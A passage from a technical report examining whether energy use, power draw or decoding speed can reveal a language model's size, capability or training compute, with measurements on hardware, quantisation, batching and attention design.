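### What the hardware factor measures

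The per-watt split follows directly from the table. Accuracy went from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. The implied power went from 293 W to 171 W:

0.232 ÷ 7.92e-4 = 293 W

0.713 ÷ 4.18e-3 = 171 W

293 ÷ 171 = 1.7

The "hardware" factor is therefore the ratio of two power draws and does not depend on the speed of the chips. A new chip that did twice the arithmetic at the same power would get a hardware factor of 1. The 1.7 is only coincidentally similar to Epoch AI's finding that leading chips have doubled their FLOP/s per watt about every two years. The 2023 figure is almost exactly the Quadro RTX 6000's rated maximum of 295 W.

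Power draw also depends on the model. The study's results for four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, run on the same M4 Max, all imply a draw of about 352 W, twice that of GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-32B's accuracy, 69.5%, is close to that of GPT-OSS-120B. If the study had used Qwen3-32B to represent 2025, the hardware factor would have been 293 ÷ 352 = 0.83, making the M4 Max look worse than the earlier hardware, and the total gain would have been 2.5-fold instead of 5.3-fold.

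A fairer split between the model's contribution and the chip's would require running the same model on both chips. GPT-OSS-120B is too large for the 24 GB of memory on the Quadro RTX 6000, but Mixtral fits on either chip if its weights are stored at 4 bits. Running Mixtral on the M4 Max would have shown how much the change of chip contributed for that model.

The absolute figures for the M4 Max also need caution. They are supposed to cover only the GPU, but Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists a maximum of 145 W at the wall for a whole Mac Studio with this chip and 36 GB of memory. The study used a 128 GB version, which may draw more, but a GPU alone drawing 352 W is hard to reconcile with Apple's figure.

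If the per-joule split works the same way, its hardware factor of 5.9 is the fall in energy per query. That energy depends partly on how long each answer takes, so the factor includes gains from faster chips. But a model that has fewer active parameters or writes shorter answers also uses less energy per query, and this method would count that saving as hardware progress.

### Why the ratio does not rank models by capability

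A model that answers 60% of questions correctly at 100 W has an accuracy per watt of 0.006, while one that answers 90% correctly at 300 W has an accuracy per watt of 0.003. The weaker model scores twice as high on this measure, although it makes four times as many mistakes.

The second model could not catch up even with a perfect score, because reaching 0.006 at 300 W would require an accuracy of 180%. Better answers can improve the ratio of a model that already scores 60% by at most a factor of 1.67, whereas power can fall by a factor of 10 or 100. A tiny chip that drew 0.01 W and guessed at random would get about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer choices per question. Its accuracy per watt would be about 10, over 1,000 times that of the best pair in the table.

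The ceiling on accuracy also makes the ratio understate progress near the top. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the errors but raises the ratio by less than 6%. The study's alternative measures replace accuracy with the inverse of perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). They have the same weakness, because perplexity cannot fall below 1, so its inverse cannot exceed 1.

This favours small models, though in different ways for the two ratios. Per joule the effect is direct, because a larger model usually needs more energy for each token. Per watt it comes mostly from the hardware, since low-power devices can only hold small models and the largest models need several chips at once. The study's results on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, show how much the choice matters:

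| Model on B200 | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Accuracy per joule | Joules per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 2.27e-3 | 8.71e-5 | 11,500 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5% | 2.75e-3 | 5.91e-5 | 16,900 |

The larger model ranks above the smaller one per watt but below it per joule, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that relative rankings hold across their measures. Qwen3-8B also ranks above GPT-OSS-120B per joule on this chip, despite being much less accurate.

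In this table, the per-watt ranking happens to match the accuracy ranking because every Qwen3 model in the comparison draws about 253 W on the B200. When power draw is constant, the ratio ranks models correctly, but accuracy alone gives the same ranking.

The agreement can disappear when power draw varies. The team also ran a small check on GAIA, a test of 165 assistant tasks that require tools, using a server with eight H100s. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 16.4% of the tasks at 1,558 W, and Qwen3-30B solved 8.6% at 822 W. Both score 0.000105 in accuracy per watt, although MiniMax-M2.5 solved almost twice as many tasks. Qwen3-30B scores nearly four times higher in accuracy per joule.

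For this reason Yang and Armour report score and energy separately rather than as a ratio. There is also a reasonable case for combining them. Researchers who keep the quantities separate often draw a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on the other. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of models answering medical questions, objects that such a front gives no way to choose among the models that are not on it. A hospital that can run only those models could use a combined score to compare them.

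But any combined score contains a judgement about how much energy an extra correct answer is worth. Dividing accuracy by power makes that judgement without stating it, by treating a doubling of accuracy as worth exactly a doubling of power. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a mixture-of-experts model, uses a more careful formula for training. It assumes that each additional point costs more compute as a model approaches a perfect score:

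Intelligence per compute = (1 − S)^(−1/α) ÷ C

Here S is the average test score between 0 and 1, C is the training compute, and α is a constant estimated from other models. With α = 0.5, cutting a model's error rate from 40% to 10% counts as a 16-fold improvement, compared with a 1.5-fold improvement in plain accuracy.

Using power in place of C in the same formula would reverse the order of the two models at 100 W and 300 W, putting the 90% model ahead by a factor of about five. With α = 2, however, the 60% model would be ahead again. The order switches at an α of about 1.26. The correction therefore removes the ceiling problem, but the ranking then depends on α. S is a better measure for someone who only wants to know which model is more capable.

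### Why a rising ratio does not reveal training compute

*InfiX-V1*'s measure cannot help an outsider estimate training compute, because training compute is an input to the formula. Accuracy per watt does not include training compute, but neither accuracy nor power indicates how many tokens a developer trained on.

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B should draw similar power on the same chip, though they differ about 7.5-fold in training compute. If accuracy on some test rose from 50% to 70% between the two, accuracy per watt would rise 1.4-fold. In the *Intelligence per Watt* study, moving a Qwen3 model from the M4 Max to the B200 also raised accuracy per watt 1.4-fold, with no additional training. An outsider who saw only accuracy per watt could not tell whether a gain came from a model trained with more compute or from a different chip.

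Even if the chip stays the same and the whole gain comes from accuracy, the cause may be better data or distillation instead of more training compute. The ratio can also rise while training compute falls, if a smaller model runs on a low-power device and loses only a little accuracy. The 5.3-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 is therefore not evidence that training compute grew.

### What accuracy per watt is good for

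Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked how much useful work a device can do within a limited power supply, and the ratio suits that question. They recommend the per-watt version where heat is the main constraint and the per-joule version where total energy is. The ratio works best when the buyer has already set a minimum accuracy and wants to compare the models that pass. Without a minimum, a device with a fixed power limit should run the most accurate model that stays under the limit.

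Energy per answer is useful for estimating how many questions a battery-powered device can answer on one charge. At 943 J per answer, the Gemma model on the Jetson board could answer about 190 questions on a 50 Wh battery, which holds 180,000 J. If only half of the answers were correct, it would give about 95 correct answers, which is the accuracy per joule multiplied by the battery's energy.

Saad-Falcon and Narayan report in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, a retrospective on their work, that Nvidia, IBM Research and the chip company SambaNova have adopted the measure or written about it. These companies mostly sell or design systems for running models, so a figure that describes the model and chip together is useful to them.

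The study's most practical result, however, does not depend on the ratio. The team simulated a day of 80 million queries, in which a router sent each query either to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip. Routing queries correctly 80% of the time used 64% less energy than sending them all to the large model. This calculation required separate measurements of which queries each model could answer and how much energy each answer took.

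## What measured energy reveals about size and capability

Yang and Armour's measurements allow a broad test of energy as a proxy for size and capability. They cover 86 checkpoints (released sets of weights) from eleven families, with 0.8 billion to 400 billion total parameters and equal numbers of dense and mixture-of-experts models. Some models can answer either directly or after reasoning at length, which developers call thinking mode. Counting the two modes separately gives 134 configurations.

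Yang and Armour ran each configuration on seven benchmarks, which test instruction following, knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and tool use. They kept the GPUs saturated, with more requests always waiting than a GPU could process at once, as in a busy commercial service. They measured the GPUs' energy use while each model answered the benchmark questions themselves, so the figures include every reasoning token. The overall figure for a configuration is the average energy of one run through a benchmark, calculated so that the longest benchmarks do not dominate.

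No single machine suited every model, so the study sorted the models into three groups by memory requirement. It ran the smallest group on a desktop graphics card, the middle group on a workstation card and the largest on a server with eight H100s. Running the middle group on other hardware changed the energy totals but hardly changed the models' ranking.

### Energy and the number of parameters

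In these runs, energy use correlated more closely with the number of tokens generated (rank correlation 0.70 to 0.79) than with active parameters (0.28 to 0.52). Even ranking configurations by token count put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order of energy use, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by active parameters would put roughly 32–41% in the wrong order, according to a standard conversion from rank correlation that assumes bell-shaped distributions. (The same conversion gives 20–25% for token counts, close to what Yang and Armour measured.) Someone who used energy to decide which of two models was larger would therefore be wrong about a third of the time or more.

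Grouping the models by memory makes this a harder test, because each group covers only part of the range of sizes. Energy would surely distinguish a model with 1 billion active parameters from one with 100 billion, but people rarely need a proxy to detect a difference that large.

The correlation is weak because energy per run is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and size mainly affects the energy per token. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, token counts varied 6- to 14-fold and energy per token varied 3- to 10-fold, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

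Energy use need not be proportional to model size, even when token counts match. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same card, but their energy use differed 23-fold and their size only about sixfold (12 billion parameters against an effective 2 billion).

### Energy and test scores

On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, 29 configurations answered at least 80% of questions correctly. Their energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 Wh for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort to 50 Wh for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 with thinking on, a 33-fold spread. These two ran on different hardware, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, the spread was 12- to 36-fold in every five-point band of accuracy from 40% to 90%. Across the benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and energy per correct answer was only 0.12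 to 0.37.

The score–energy frontier (the Pareto front for these two measures) shows the same thing for the whole set of tests. Only 21 of the 82 configurations in the main comparison were on it. IBM's Granite-4.2-30B with thinking on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh. It was off the frontier because Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Granite used 27 times as much energy, so an observer who took high energy use as a sign of capability would have wrongly ranked it far ahead of Gemma.

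That pair is the extreme case. A configuration off the frontier typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well.

On the frontier, more energy goes with a higher score by definition, because a configuration that used more energy for a lower score would not be on it. To use this relation on a closed model, an outsider would have to know that the model was on the frontier, and three-quarters of the configurations in the study were not. Near the top, small gains in score also take much more energy. In each group, the highest-scoring configuration had thinking on, but one with thinking off scored within five points of it using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

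An outsider who measures only energy would also miss progress over time. Yang and Armour compared 30 cases in which a developer replaced a model with a successor of the same size. With thinking off, the successors gained 7.6 points at about the same energy. This fits the example of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The sample has few models from before mid-2025, though, so it can't establish a long-term trend.

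### One set of weights, many energy figures

Turning thinking on changes neither a model's weights nor its training compute. Across Yang and Armour's 44 pairs, it raised energy use 3.7-fold, but the median gain in score was only 4.5 points, and scores fell in eight pairs.

Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models 12.0, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7. Some of the Qwen losses come from the test conditions. The study limited answers to between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the limit before giving it. Models hit the limit on 3% of requests with thinking off and 17% with it on. The four Qwen configurations that lost the most hit it on 25–62% of requests.

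Yang and Armour then reran four thinking configurations with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit above 32,000 increased scores on the 2026 AIME by 7 to 25 points and multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved from last of the four at 32,000 tokens to first at the largest limit. The token limit can therefore affect which model looks more capable, as well as how much energy a model uses.

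The task matters as much as the mode. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured Qwen 3 32B on a single B200 chip, once in ordinary conversation with reasoning off and once on graduate-level science problems with reasoning on:

| Qwen 3 32B | Conversation | Science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch that fits | 512 | 128 |
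| Energy per token at that batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

The answers to the science problems used 23 times as much energy. Most of the difference comes from their length, but each token also used twice as much energy, partly because long answers take up memory, so fewer requests can run at once. An observer who mistook this for a 23-fold difference in training compute would be off by about two years of frontier growth, at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year.

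Other comparisons give different ratios. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Energy Score project, led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, found a 30-fold average difference in energy use over 1,000 prompts between reasoning models and models that either lacked the ability or had it turned off. Because it included models without the ability, that comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking as the 44 pairs do.

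### Energy per token under a fixed workload

Much of this variation comes from not fixing the length of each model's answers. Comparing energy per token at the same prompt length, answer length and batch size would be a fairer test of the proxy.

Several studies have found that larger models use more energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy use on a single A100 rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, with a straight line explaining 99.8% of the variation. *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025) found a nearly linear relation within Pythia, a family of models that share one design, except that the 410-million-parameter model used about as much energy as the 1-billion-parameter one. That study also compared four models with different designs, each with about 3 billion parameters, and found only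 marginal differences in energy use. Chung and colleagues found that energy per token rose with size among the dense Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Yang and Armour's study also includes a test of this kind. They reran seven configurations, drawn from only four checkpoints, on the eight-H100 server with one request at a time. Energy per token rose with active parameters, from 9.8 J at 12 billion to 33 J for a dense model with 70 billion, and barely differed between a mathematics and a programming benchmark. However, a 5.8-fold difference in active parameters produced only a 3.4-fold difference in energy.

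Energy use indicates model size better than power draw does. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, average power rose only from 493 to 516 W with model size. Larger models use more energy per token mostly because each token takes longer.

### Attention design and context length

The relation is much less reliable when models differ in how they handle attention. A model stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them at every step. It reads this store, the KV cache, each time it generates a token. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. In older designs, every head has its own keys and values (multi-head attention). In most newer ones, several heads share a set (grouped-query attention), which makes the cache several times smaller.

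Requests in a batch share each fetch of the weights, but every request has its own cache. With a single short request, the weights make up most of what the chip reads, so energy depends mainly on the model's size. The chip can read more cache data than weights when it serves many long requests.

*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) shows the change with measurements of four models on an A100. The measurements cover only the decode phase, and the last two columns give joules per token.

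| Model | Parameters | Attention | 1 request, 128-token prompt | 8 requests, 1,800-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | Multi-head | 1.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | Grouped-query | 3.67 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | Multi-head | 3.86 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | Grouped-query, limited range | 3.93 | 0.76 |

With one short request, larger models used more energy. But with eight long requests, Phi-3 Mini used almost twice as much energy per token as Mistral-7B, even though Mistral-7B has nearly twice as many parameters.

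Even the column that puts the models in the right order is a poor guide to how much they differ, since Mistral used only 7% more energy than Gemma. Both took about 26 milliseconds per token, and an A100 can read the weights of either in less than half that time, so software overhead at each step probably masked much of the difference in size. The figures are also not very repeatable. In a separate set of runs at the same stated settings, Chkir and colleagues measured 2.33 J for Gemma and 4.89 J for Mistral, about twice as much.

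*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal between two Microsoft models. Phi-3 Small has 7 billion parameters and Phi-3 Mini has 3.8 billion, but Small can use less energy per request when batches are large. Mini's cache takes three times as much memory as Small's, so fewer requests fit on the chip at once.

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough controlled test. It uses measurements of 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, all run on H100s at 16-bit precision with the same 49 combinations of prompt and answer length. On average, Qwen2 1.5B generated 49 tokens per joule and OPT 1.3B only 21, although OPT is the smaller model. An outsider who assumed that energy per token was proportional to size and calibrated on Qwen2 would estimate that OPT has 3.6 billion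 parameters, 2.7 times the true number.

Their formula shows where the difference comes from:

Energy per output token = a·d²·L·(I ÷ O) + b·d·L·R·(I + O/2) + (c + e·d·L)

Here d is the model's width, L is its number of layers, and R is the number of key-value sets per head (1 for multi-head attention, and as low as 1/7 among these models). I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens, and a, b, c and e are constants fitted to the data. The formula's three parts correspond to reading the prompt, reading the cache, and the remaining work for each new token. With 512 tokens in and 512 out, the formula gives 0.051 J per token for OPT 1.3B and 0.014 J for Llama 3.2 1B, and the cache accounts for most of the difference.

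Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues tested the formula on unfamiliar models by fitting it to twelve of the thirteen models and predicting the energy per token of the one left out, repeating this for each model. The formula explained 94% of the variation, with an average error of 13%. An earlier formula that uses only parameter count explained 46%, with an average error of 45%. So energy per token is quite predictable from a model's design, but much less so from its parameter count alone.

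Inferring a model's size from its energy use is harder, because one energy reading cannot determine d, L and R together. Varying the workload would help. Only the prompt-reading part of the formula grows with d²·L, which is roughly proportional to a dense model's parameter count, so energy use should track size more closely in a test with long prompts and very short answers than in one with long answers.

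### Mixture-of-experts models

All 13 of those models are dense, whereas many leading open-weight models are mixtures of experts, for which it isn't clear whether energy should track total or active parameters. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models and found that the dense 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as the 30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but only 3 billion active. The dense model has about ten times as many active parameters, so the energy ratio understates that difference. The 235B-A22B used more energy per token than the dense 32B despite having fewer active parameters, because its full set of weights needs more chips.

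*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters, with the dense Llama-3.2-1B on a small Nvidia Jetson board. OLMoE used 2.1 times as much energy per token. The paper concludes that energy on such devices tracks total parameters, but the energy ratio of 2.1 lies between the models' ratios of active parameters (1.3) and total parameters (6.9).

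When a mixture-of-experts model processes a batch, each token may go to different experts, so the chip has to fetch every expert that any token needs. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) predicts energy for dense models to within about 2% from the bytes a chip reads and the time it takes. It cautions that the same approach needs more information for mixtures of experts, because the chip can read different amounts of weight data for two models with equal active parameters and batch sizes.

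### Who could use energy as a size signal

Researchers had the weights for all of these measurements, and anyone with the weights can count the parameters. Energy measurements could add information only for someone who can meter the hardware but not inspect the model, such as an inspector at a data centre. Chung and colleagues found that batch size alone can change energy per token three- to fivefold, so readings from ordinary traffic would not be enough. The inspector would need the operator to run a fixed set of requests, preferably one at a time, and would need to know the chip, the number format and the type of attention.

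For a dense model, such a test might give the parameter count to within a factor of 2 or 3. If the number of training tokens were known, the estimate of training compute would be accurate to within the same factor, which is about the precision of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. If the number of tokens is unknown, that alone makes the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model uncertain by a factor of 15 in either direction.

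## How hardware, numerical precision and metering change the result

People who want to compare models by energy or speed often propose testing them all on "standard hardware". Besides the chip, such a standard would have to specify the number format of the weights, the batch size, the lengths of the prompts and answers, the serving software (the program that schedules requests and runs the model) and how the tester meters the electricity.

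Some changes in hardware, numerical precision or metering only rescale the results. If a different chip doubles every model's energy use, the ranking stays the same, and anyone who has run one model on both chips can convert the other figures. Other changes affect some models much more than others and so change the ranking. No single conversion factor can correct for that, so these conditions have to be the same for every model compared.

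### The chip

The choice of chip mostly rescales energy use. Yang and Armour ran the same 47 configurations on four Nvidia machines and compared energy use with that of a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000.

| Machine | Energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|
| GB10, a small desktop computer | 0.53–0.62 |
| GH200, a server chip | 0.61–0.77 |
| Two RTX A6000s, older workstation cards | 1.9–2.2 |

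A model can therefore use three to four times as much energy on one machine as on another. But the models' energy use on every machine had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their energy use on the reference card, and test scores typically moved by less than a point. The correlation was high partly because energy use varied so widely between models that a modest shift rarely changed their order. The ranges in the table come from differences in number format, so the order of two models could still change if they use different formats and their energy use is within about 20%.

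All four machines use Nvidia chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared two less similar chips, Nvidia's B200 and Apple's M4 Max. The B200 had 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt on all four Qwen3 models, but the ratio for accuracy per joule ranged from 1.6 for GPT-OSS-120B to 2.3 for Qwen3-8B. As a result, Qwen3-8B clearly beat GPT-OSS-120B in accuracy per joule on the B200, but the two were level within measurement error on the M4 Max, at 3.8e-5 and 4.2e-5.

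Which machine looks better can also depend on the measure. On 80 tasks in a computer terminal, the M4 Max had 3.7 times the accuracy per watt of a server with eight H100s when both ran MiniMax-M2.5. The server had three times the accuracy per joule, because it drew about four times as much power but finished 11 times faster. The M4 Max ran a quantised copy of the model to fit it into memory, so the machines differed in number format as well as chip.

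### Models that do not fit the standard machine

A standard machine limits which models anyone can test, because the weights have to fit in its memory with room left for the KV cache. For a mixture-of-experts model, all the parameters have to fit, not only the active ones. At 16 bits, a billion parameters take up 2 GB, so a 30-billion-parameter model needs 60 GB, too much for the 32 GB desktop card that Yang and Armour used for their smallest models. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB even at 8 bits, more than the 640 GB of a server with eight H100s.

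A model too large for the chip's own memory can still run if some of its weights are kept in the computer's ordinary memory and sent to the chip when needed. Yang and Armour tried this on a GH200 with two Qwen3.5 models, which had 57% and 91% of their weights outside the chip's memory. Scores on two of the three tests changed by at most 1.2 points, but energy per token was 1.8 to 7.2 times what the trend for models that fit would predict from active parameters. Inferring size from energy would therefore greatly overestimate both models.

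A machine large enough for every model creates the opposite problem, since smaller models use only part of it. Handling one request at a time, the eight-H100 server drew 1.7 to 1.9 kW with mixture-of-experts models and 3.2 kW with a dense 70-billion-parameter model. Much of that power probably goes to keeping eight chips running, whatever the model. This may partly explain why energy per token rose only 3.4-fold in that test when active parameters rose 5.8-fold.

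### Number formats and the bandwidth limit

Developers have usually released weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. Quantisation rounds them to a format with fewer bits, so each weight takes up one byte at 8 bits or half a byte at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. To limit the rounding error, groups of weights usually share a scaling factor that spreads the 16 values over the range of the group's weights.

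Smaller weights speed up decoding because the chip spends most of its time fetching them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, takes the time per token on a single chip to be the longer of two times: the time to read the weights from memory and the time to do the arithmetic. Take a dense model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits on a chip that reads 4.8 TB per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Reading 60 GB takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 6e10 FLOP, which takes only 0.06 milliseconds at 1e15 FLOP/s. At batch size 1, memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) therefore sets the maximum speed:

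Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per weight)

An observer who knows the chip can rearrange this formula to estimate the number of active parameters from the speed, but must know or guess the number format. The last column shows the estimate assuming 16 bits.

| Format | Weights to read | Maximum speed | Inferred size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 60 GB | 80 tokens per second | 30 billion |
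| 8-bit | 30 GB | 160 tokens per second | 15 billion |
| 4-bit | 15 GB | 320 tokens per second | 7.5 billion |

The same model can thus appear four times smaller than it is. An observer who assumed 4 bits for a 16-bit model would instead overestimate its size, inferring 120 billion parameters. Real chips also fall short of their peak bandwidth. Erdil assumes they sustain about 75% of it, which would reduce the 16-bit speed to 60 tokens per second. An observer who did not correct for this would infer 40 billion parameters.

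The fourfold gain applies only when reading weights takes nearly all the time. When a model runs on several chips, the chips must also exchange results at every layer, and smaller weights do not shorten that delay. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil calculates that an efficient provider would offer 83 tokens per second at 16 bits and 122 at 4 bits, only 1.5 times as fast. Most of the benefit is a saving in hardware, since the 4-bit version needs 4 chips and the 16-bit version needs 13.

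### What lower precision does to energy and scores

Lower precision also saves energy, and the amount depends on how busy the chip is. On machines saturated with requests, Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit model versions released by the same developers. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, and their scores fell by a median of 0.15 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Energy fell by less than half even though the weights were half the size, presumably because the chip also uses energy to read the cache and do arithmetic. The saving ranged from 16% on the RTX 5090 desktop card to 31% on the RTX PRO 6000.

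Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy by a factor of 3 to 3.5 when they ran one query at a time (batch size 1). Their main text gives this as the saving for each step in precision, but their worked example shows that it covers both steps together. A saving this large makes sense at batch size 1, where the weights make up most of what the chip reads.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' models lost about 2.5 points of accuracy at each step down in precision, including the step to 8 bits, where Yang and Armour measured no loss. The difference may come from how the teams obtained the low-precision versions. Yang and Armour used only versions that developers had released, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues made their own with standard tools when no official version existed. The two teams also used different tests.

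Accuracy can also differ between devices at the same 4-bit precision. Qwen3-4B scored 44.5% on the M4 Max and 38.0% on an iPhone 16 Pro. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the gap to the way Apple's phone software quantises the weights and to the phone's small memory. The phone drew 9.5 W and the M4 Max drew 240 W, so the phone's accuracy per watt works out at about 22 times that of the M4 Max. The study reports a sevenfold advantage, which does not match its own accuracy and power readings.

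Quantisation can make a large model look like a small one on several measures at once. In the same study, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits scored 49.0% on SuperGPQA and Qwen3-4B at 16 bits scored 48.5%. Their weights take up about 7 GB and 8 GB respectively, so their speeds at batch size 1 should also be similar. An observer who knew only the score and speed could hardly tell them apart, although the larger model took 3.5 times as much compute to train if both saw the same number of tokens.

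### Models released only in low precision

A tester could try to avoid the problem by running every model at 16 bits, but some models have no 16-bit release. Yang and Armour list OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as available only with most of their weights at 4 bits, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only in a mixture of 4 and 8 bits. Converting these weights to 16 bits would not restore the precision lost in rounding. The model would use more memory and energy without getting any better, so the test would measure a version that nobody has a reason to run.

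The alternative is to test each model in the format its developer released. This is closer to real use, but part of any difference in energy use then comes from the format. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's 4-bit weights surely helped it use so little energy per correct answer on AIME. That is a real advantage to someone interested only in cost, but any estimate of the model's size has to correct for it.

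Correcting for numerical precision requires the size of the stored weights, because a model in a 4-bit format can average more than 4 bits per parameter. By Yang and Armour's figures, GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters in 60.8 GiB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. A 4-bit version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano averages about 5.2 bits. Scaling factors take up some of the extra space, and developers often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision.

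A chip can also store weights in one number format and compute in another. The RTX A6000 cannot compute with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so in Yang and Armour's runs it read 8-bit weights but did the arithmetic at 16 bits. Newer cards did both at 8 bits. The same 8-bit weights can therefore save different amounts of energy on different chips, which makes it harder to correct for chip and format separately.

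### Batch size

Batching changes energy per answer more than the chip or the number format does, and it can change how models rank. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured three models on a B200 with one query at a time and with 64 at once.

| Model | Accuracy per joule, batch size 1 | Accuracy per joule, batch size 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9e-5 | 1.05e-3 | 11.8-fold |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.2e-5 | 8.1e-4 | 11.2-fold |
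| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7e-5 | 1.32e-3 | 19.7-fold |

GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the rankings as stable. Yang and Armour found a similarly uneven effect in the opposite direction, from saturated serving to one request at a time. Energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average, with increases ranging from 2.9-fold to 18.5-fold. With a range that wide, a model that uses half as much energy as another under saturated serving could easily use more when handling one request at a time.

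Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule move in opposite directions as batch size increases. When the batch grew from 1 to 64 for Qwen3-8B, the B200's power draw rose from 255 to 883 W, while the energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 J. If accuracy stayed the same, accuracy per watt fell by a factor of 3.5 while accuracy per joule rose almost twelvefold.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the batch size also determines how many of the weights the chip reads. Erdil gives a formula for the average share of the experts (the separate blocks of parameters) that at least one token in the batch needs:

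Share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here b is the batch size and s is the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. The formula assumes that tokens go to experts at random and equally often. If each token uses one expert in 16, the chip reads 6% of the experts at batch size 1, 64% at batch size 16 and 98% at batch size 64. Speed therefore reflects the active parameters at batch size 1, but in a moderate batch the chip reads nearly all the parameters at each step. At very large batches the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so speed again depends mainly on the active parameters.

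GPT-OSS-120B gained more from batching than a dense model did, although by this reasoning a mixture-of-experts model should gain less. It has only 5.1 billion active parameters at about 4.5 bits each, which a B200 can read in less than half a millisecond. Software overhead probably took up most of each step at batch size 1, so there was more to gain from sharing the step among 64 queries.

### Long answers and long prompts

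Energy per token rises as a text gets longer, even within a single answer, and a short test would not measure this increase. In Yang and Armour's runs with limits of up to 128,000 tokens, the last tokens used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000. As the answers grew, their caches filled the memory, and the number of requests the chip could run together fell to 19–37% of its initial level, while power stayed at 78–94%.

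The effect also depends on the model's design. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 KB of cache for each token of text. With 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for every new token. With seven such requests in a batch, they read 252 GB of cache, which is more than the model's 244 GB of weights. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 KB per token, although it has over five times as many parameters in total. The two models could therefore rank differently in a test with short texts than in one with long texts.

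### Serving software and speculative decoding

The choice of serving software usually makes much less difference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran models on the M4 Max with vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, and accuracy per watt changed by 3–12%. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.87 to 0.93, which means the programs ordered about 4–7% of model pairs differently. Software can therefore matter when two models are nearly level.

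The gains can be much larger when a company improves its whole system over time. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the energy used for a median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold in one year. They attribute the drop to the company's efficiency work, though the models behind the app may also have changed. An outsider who used energy to measure model size would have concluded that the model had shrunk to about a thirtieth of its former size.

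Speculative decoding, a widely used technique, gets around the bandwidth limit. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. It accepts each draft token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assign to that token. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and picks a replacement token. This rule gives the text exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone, so an outsider cannot tell from the output that the operator is using the technique.

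If each draft token has the same chance α of acceptance and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, Erdil puts the average number of tokens per pass at:

Tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

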